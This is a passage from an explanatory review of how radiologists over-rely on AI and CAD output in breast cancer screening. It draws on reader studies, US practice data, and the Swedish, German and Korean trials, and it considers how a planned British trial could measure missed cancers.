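Another approach is to keep the AI's answer from the reader and combine the two judgements afterwards. Berger and colleagues propose having a person and an AI judge each case independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if not, a second person decides. Berger and colleagues used answers that people had given without AI to calculate how this would have worked in their ten datasets, none of which involved mammograms.

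On average, the method was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. It was about 10 points more accurate when the AI was right and 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases.

People and AI often make the same mistakes, so a second person is a weak safeguard. When the AI wrongly disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, whereas people who received the AI's advice directly kept their own right answer 80% of the time. Independence improves the average result but doesn't solve the problem of wrong AI output.

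The least accurate third of people gained the most from the method, 8 points more than from AI advice, compared with 1.9 points more for the most accurate third. The gain for the most accurate people may partly reflect luck, because Berger and colleagues used the same unaided answers to rank people and to calculate the combined result. The method requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse than AI advice when that person was a low performer.

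Berger and colleagues also compared their method with AI advice that included an explanation, which is meant to help people judge whether the AI is right. Their method was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists diagnosing skin cancer, advice with an explanation was no better than plain advice.

The 2010 study provides some direct evidence for mammograms. It also combined each reader's score for a finding with CAD's score for the same spot, without showing the reader CAD's score. All nine readers did better with this formula than alone, including the radiologist who had done worse when using CAD herself. On average, the radiologists scored higher with the formula than when they used CAD on request, while the non-radiologists scored lower. Across all nine readers, the difference between the two methods wasn't significant. Wrong CAD output can still cause errors with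 the formula. If CAD didn't mark a finding, the formula gives it a CAD score of zero, which makes a cancer that CAD missed look less suspicious.

If a woman is recalled whenever either the reader or the AI flags her, the AI can never cancel a reader's finding. In the Italian study by Brancato and colleagues, this rule gave a sensitivity about 7 percentage points higher than letting readers see the AI's output. But it would have wrongly flagged about 46 of the 270 breasts without cancer, instead of 22.

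Sending disagreements to another reader can remove some of those false alarms, but it can also lose some of the extra cancer detections, as happened in the British simulation where AI replaced the second reader.

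## What has been seen in clinical screening

Harm from over-reliance is much harder to detect in ordinary screening than in an experiment, because readers see few AI errors and nobody knows at the time which women have cancer. Researchers have mostly looked for it indirectly, by comparing cancer detection and recalls with and without AI support.

### CAD in American practice

CAD spread quickly after American regulators approved it in 1998. By 2008, radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, at a cost of more than $400 million a year, according to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*. Early studies were promising, and a large British trial found that one reader with CAD performed about as well as two readers.

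Results from ordinary practice were less encouraging. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton et al., 2007) covered 43 American facilities between 1998 and 2002. Overall accuracy, measured by the area under the curve, was 0.871 with computer-aided detection (CAD) and 0.919 without it. At the seven facilities that introduced CAD during the study, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 300 more false alarms per 10,000 women without cancer. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the increase could be due to chance.

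Fenton and colleagues repeated the comparison with more than 1.6 million mammograms in *Effectiveness of Computer-Aided Detection in Community Mammography Practice* (2011). Specificity was again lower with CAD, and sensitivity was no better. CAD also did not lead to earlier-stage detection of invasive cancers, according to the summary of the study in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

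The extra false alarms would be expected if readers followed some of CAD's many false prompts. But facilities that bought CAD may have differed from those that didn't, and other things may have changed at those facilities when they introduced it. The researchers also had no record of where CAD placed its prompts, so they couldn't tell which recalls followed a false one. The sensitivity results are just as hard to interpret, because gains on marked cancers could have cancelled out losses on unmarked ones.

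Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared mammograms read with and without computer-aided detection (CAD) in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Across 271 radiologists, sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without it, and specificity was almost identical. But among the 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and others without it, the odds of detecting a cancer were about half as high with CAD (odds ratio 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.97). For a radiologist who finds 87% of cancers without CAD, that odds ratio would mean finding about 78% with it.

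This is the best evidence from ordinary practice that readers do worse with CAD than without it. It is still weaker than a reader study, because the radiologists read different women's mammograms with and without CAD. They may have done worse with CAD because it made them less careful, or because they happened to use it on harder cases. The confidence interval also comes close to including no effect.

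### A randomised trial in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned more than 105,000 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading, to avoid differences between the groups. The final results appear in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. The table adds counts from the trial's earlier publications.

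| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer (calculated) | 772 | 765 |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |

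These results are good for AI-supported screening but weaker evidence about missed cancers than some reports suggest. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial achieved its main aim, which was to show that AI-supported screening didn't raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

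The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from fewer interval cancers. If the AI group had found the same 338 cancers at screening but had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening round, and a few might never have caused harm.

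The trial tested a whole workflow, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on examinations with scores of 8 and above. Radiologists could see the risk score from the start, but were instructed to read the images before turning on the marks. They were also instructed to recall women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

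The marks alone therefore can't explain the result. Fewer readings per woman should, if anything, have reduced detection. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about 23 cancers in a group of this size. The AI's scores and marks, and the instruction to recall the highest-risk women, more than made up for any such loss.

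The readers were 16 breast radiologists. Fourteen had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and 12 read at least 5,000 cases a year. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read examinations alone. The trial therefore didn't test inexperienced readers working alone with AI, which would be the most worrying use of AI by non-experts. ecancer reports that the researchers listed this as a limitation.

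The trial could support a comparison by reader, because each radiologist rolled a die before a session to decide which group's examinations to read, so the same people read for both groups. Gommers and colleagues list sensitivity results by the women's age, breast density and type of cancer, but not by reader. A breakdown by experience would be of little use anyway, since only two of the radiologists had five years' experience or less.

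The researchers also didn't run the AI on the control group's mammograms, so they couldn't compare how often readers in the two groups found cancers that the AI scored as low risk. One would expect omission errors among those cancers. Running the AI on the stored control images would make the comparison possible.

### Cancers tagged as normal in Germany

The German PRAIM study, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), did run the AI on both groups. In it, 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the mammograms of 461,818 women. The radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, and an examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used it.

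Screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Recall rates were similar. The researchers didn't exclude any readers for lack of experience, but they report no results by experience. Vara, which makes the AI, employed some of the researchers.

The AI tagged examinations that it rated clearly unsuspicious as "normal" in the worklist, before the radiologist opened them. If it rated an examination highly suspicious, it showed an alert with the suspicious area marked, but only after the radiologist had judged the examination normal.

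Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their assessment in 1,077 cases (48%). Screening eventually found cancer in 204 of those women. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be too strong, because the other reader could have flagged some of them. The other 873 changes did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. Most did no lasting harm, because the radiologists who jointly review suspicious cases decided not to recall 536 of the women.

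The "normal" tags offer a rare chance to look for omission errors in real screening. The table compares the examinations that the AI tagged as normal in each group.

| Examinations the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Recalled, per 1,000 (calculated) | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 (calculated) | 0.13 | 0.23 |

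Readers in the AI group found 20 cancers among these examinations. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36. This difference is what one would expect if the tag sometimes led them to miss cancers they would otherwise have found.

This is weak evidence, partly because there were so few cancers that the difference could be due to chance (a rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0.31 to 1.00). The rates are also unadjusted, and readers chose when to use the AI. The older viewing software had better tools for examining suspicious images, so radiologists who noticed something odd may have switched to it, which could have moved some cancers into the control group. Readers in the AI group also recalled slightly more of the women with a "normal" tag, which is not what we would expect if they simply deferred to the tag.

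Still, the comparison helps show how much harm can go unnoticed in an overall result. Sixteen missed cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group would be about 0.06 per 1,000, while the estimated overall gain was about 1 per 1,000. The AI could therefore have caused all 16 misses and still have helped far more women than it harmed.

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tags may "exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls, but the same influence would lead to missed cancers when the tag is wrong. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations with a "normal" tag and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. These times can't show whether the tag made them hurry, because clearly normal images are quicker to read anyway and the researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group.

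### Single reading in South Korea

PRAIM and MASAI both took place in programmes that normally use two readers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) published a comment pointing out that American practices typically use one, so MASAI's results may not apply there.

A Korean study is more relevant to single reading. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer screening in mammography (AI-STREAM)* (Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results for 24,543 women. Breast radiologists found 140 cancers with AI and 123 without it, and recall rates did not differ significantly.

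Those readers were specialists, so the main result doesn't show what happens to non-experts. The study's protocol also includes a comparison of general radiologists reading with and without AI, which is closer to the question here. For now, the largest clinical comparison involving general radiologists is the American before-and-after study in which their detection rate rose by about a third.

### How overall results can hide harm

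An individual reader will rarely see a cancer in an examination that the AI has confidently classed as normal. In PRAIM, screening found 45 cancers among 262,055 such examinations, or about one in 5,800. A radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see one of these cancers roughly every two years. She could miss half of them because of the AI without noticing any change in her work, and a study of her results over one year would be unlikely to detect the effect.

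A similar loss could have gone unnoticed in the Swedish trial. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same version of the AI gave its top score to 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening. By that estimate, about 26 to 34 of the 262 cancers found in the control group would have had a lower score. In the AI group, a single radiologist would have read each such case, knowing that the AI hadn't given it the top score. If these radiologists missed 45% of the cancers they would have found without AI, the proportion implied by the British study of experienced readers, the AI group would have missed 12 to 15 cancers because of over-reliance. Overall, the AI group nevertheless found 76 more cancers than the control group.

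Better software may make such cases rarer without eliminating them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that a newer version of one commercial AI gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1% for the older version. The share of interval cancers with the top score didn't improve (44.5% and 45.0%).

A second reader can catch some of the errors, but fewer if she sees the same AI output. In the British study, readers missed 29% of the cancers that the AI missed when they read alone, and 61% when they used the AI. If two such readers made independent errors, both would miss 8% of these cancers without AI, 18% if one of them used it and 37% if both did. Readers tend to miss the same difficult cancers, so all three figures are too low, but double reading still offers less protection when the same AI influences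 both readers. For 59% of the women in PRAIM's AI group, only one reader used the AI, which may have limited the harm.

Many interval cancers are not reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only about 20% to 30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. On that basis, a reader should have found only about 19 to 28 of the 93 interval cancers in the Swedish control group. A few extra misses caused by AI would be very hard to detect among them, particularly as some missed cancers don't become apparent within two years.

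Studies that don't follow women up can't count cancers that both the AI and the readers missed. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI) in reading screening* reviewed six studies that measured how often AI was wrong. Two counted only cancers found at screening, so they would have counted any cancer missed by both as a correct negative result.

AI's effect on readers may also change as they gain experience with the software. Eisemann and colleagues collected their data while radiologists were still learning to use the AI, and AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026) notes that the Swedish trial covered only one screening round. Neither study can show how years of use affect readers.

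### What a British trial could reveal

EDITH, a British trial that the government announced in February 2025, will test AI as the second reader. Researchers plan to include nearly 700,000 women. A trial of that size could measure the effect on interval cancers much more precisely than the Swedish one. If half of the women had AI-supported screening, and interval cancers were as common as in the Swedish control group, the other half would have about 600 interval cancers. A 12% reduction would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 22%, so researchers could probably distinguish it from no effect.

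Whether it could also reveal over-reliance depends on when the human readers see the AI's output. If the first reader decides without seeing it, the AI can't mislead her at that point. It could still influence whoever settles a disagreement between her and the AI, as in the British simulation where readers overruled some of the AI's correct recalls.

In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD study, radiologists did the first readings without seeing the AI's results, and examinations with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Eisemann and colleagues report that AI plus one radiologist found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. These figures are evidence that AI can be useful as a reader, but they don't show how people read when they can see its output.

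To measure over-reliance, the British researchers would need to record each reader's decision before and after seeing the AI's output, along with any cancer diagnosed later. Running the AI on the control group's mammograms without showing readers the output would let them check how often unaided readers find the cancers it misses. With this many women, there might be enough of those cancers to compare readers by experience or annual caseload, if enough less experienced readers take part.

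The AI's error rate in earlier tests may not reliably predict how often it will mislead readers in the trial. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers ran Google's system on 9,266 cases at 12 British sites, without letting it affect care, its scores shifted enough that they had to recalibrate the threshold. Britain screens women every three years, so the count of interval cancers won't be complete until at least three years after the trial's last mammogram.
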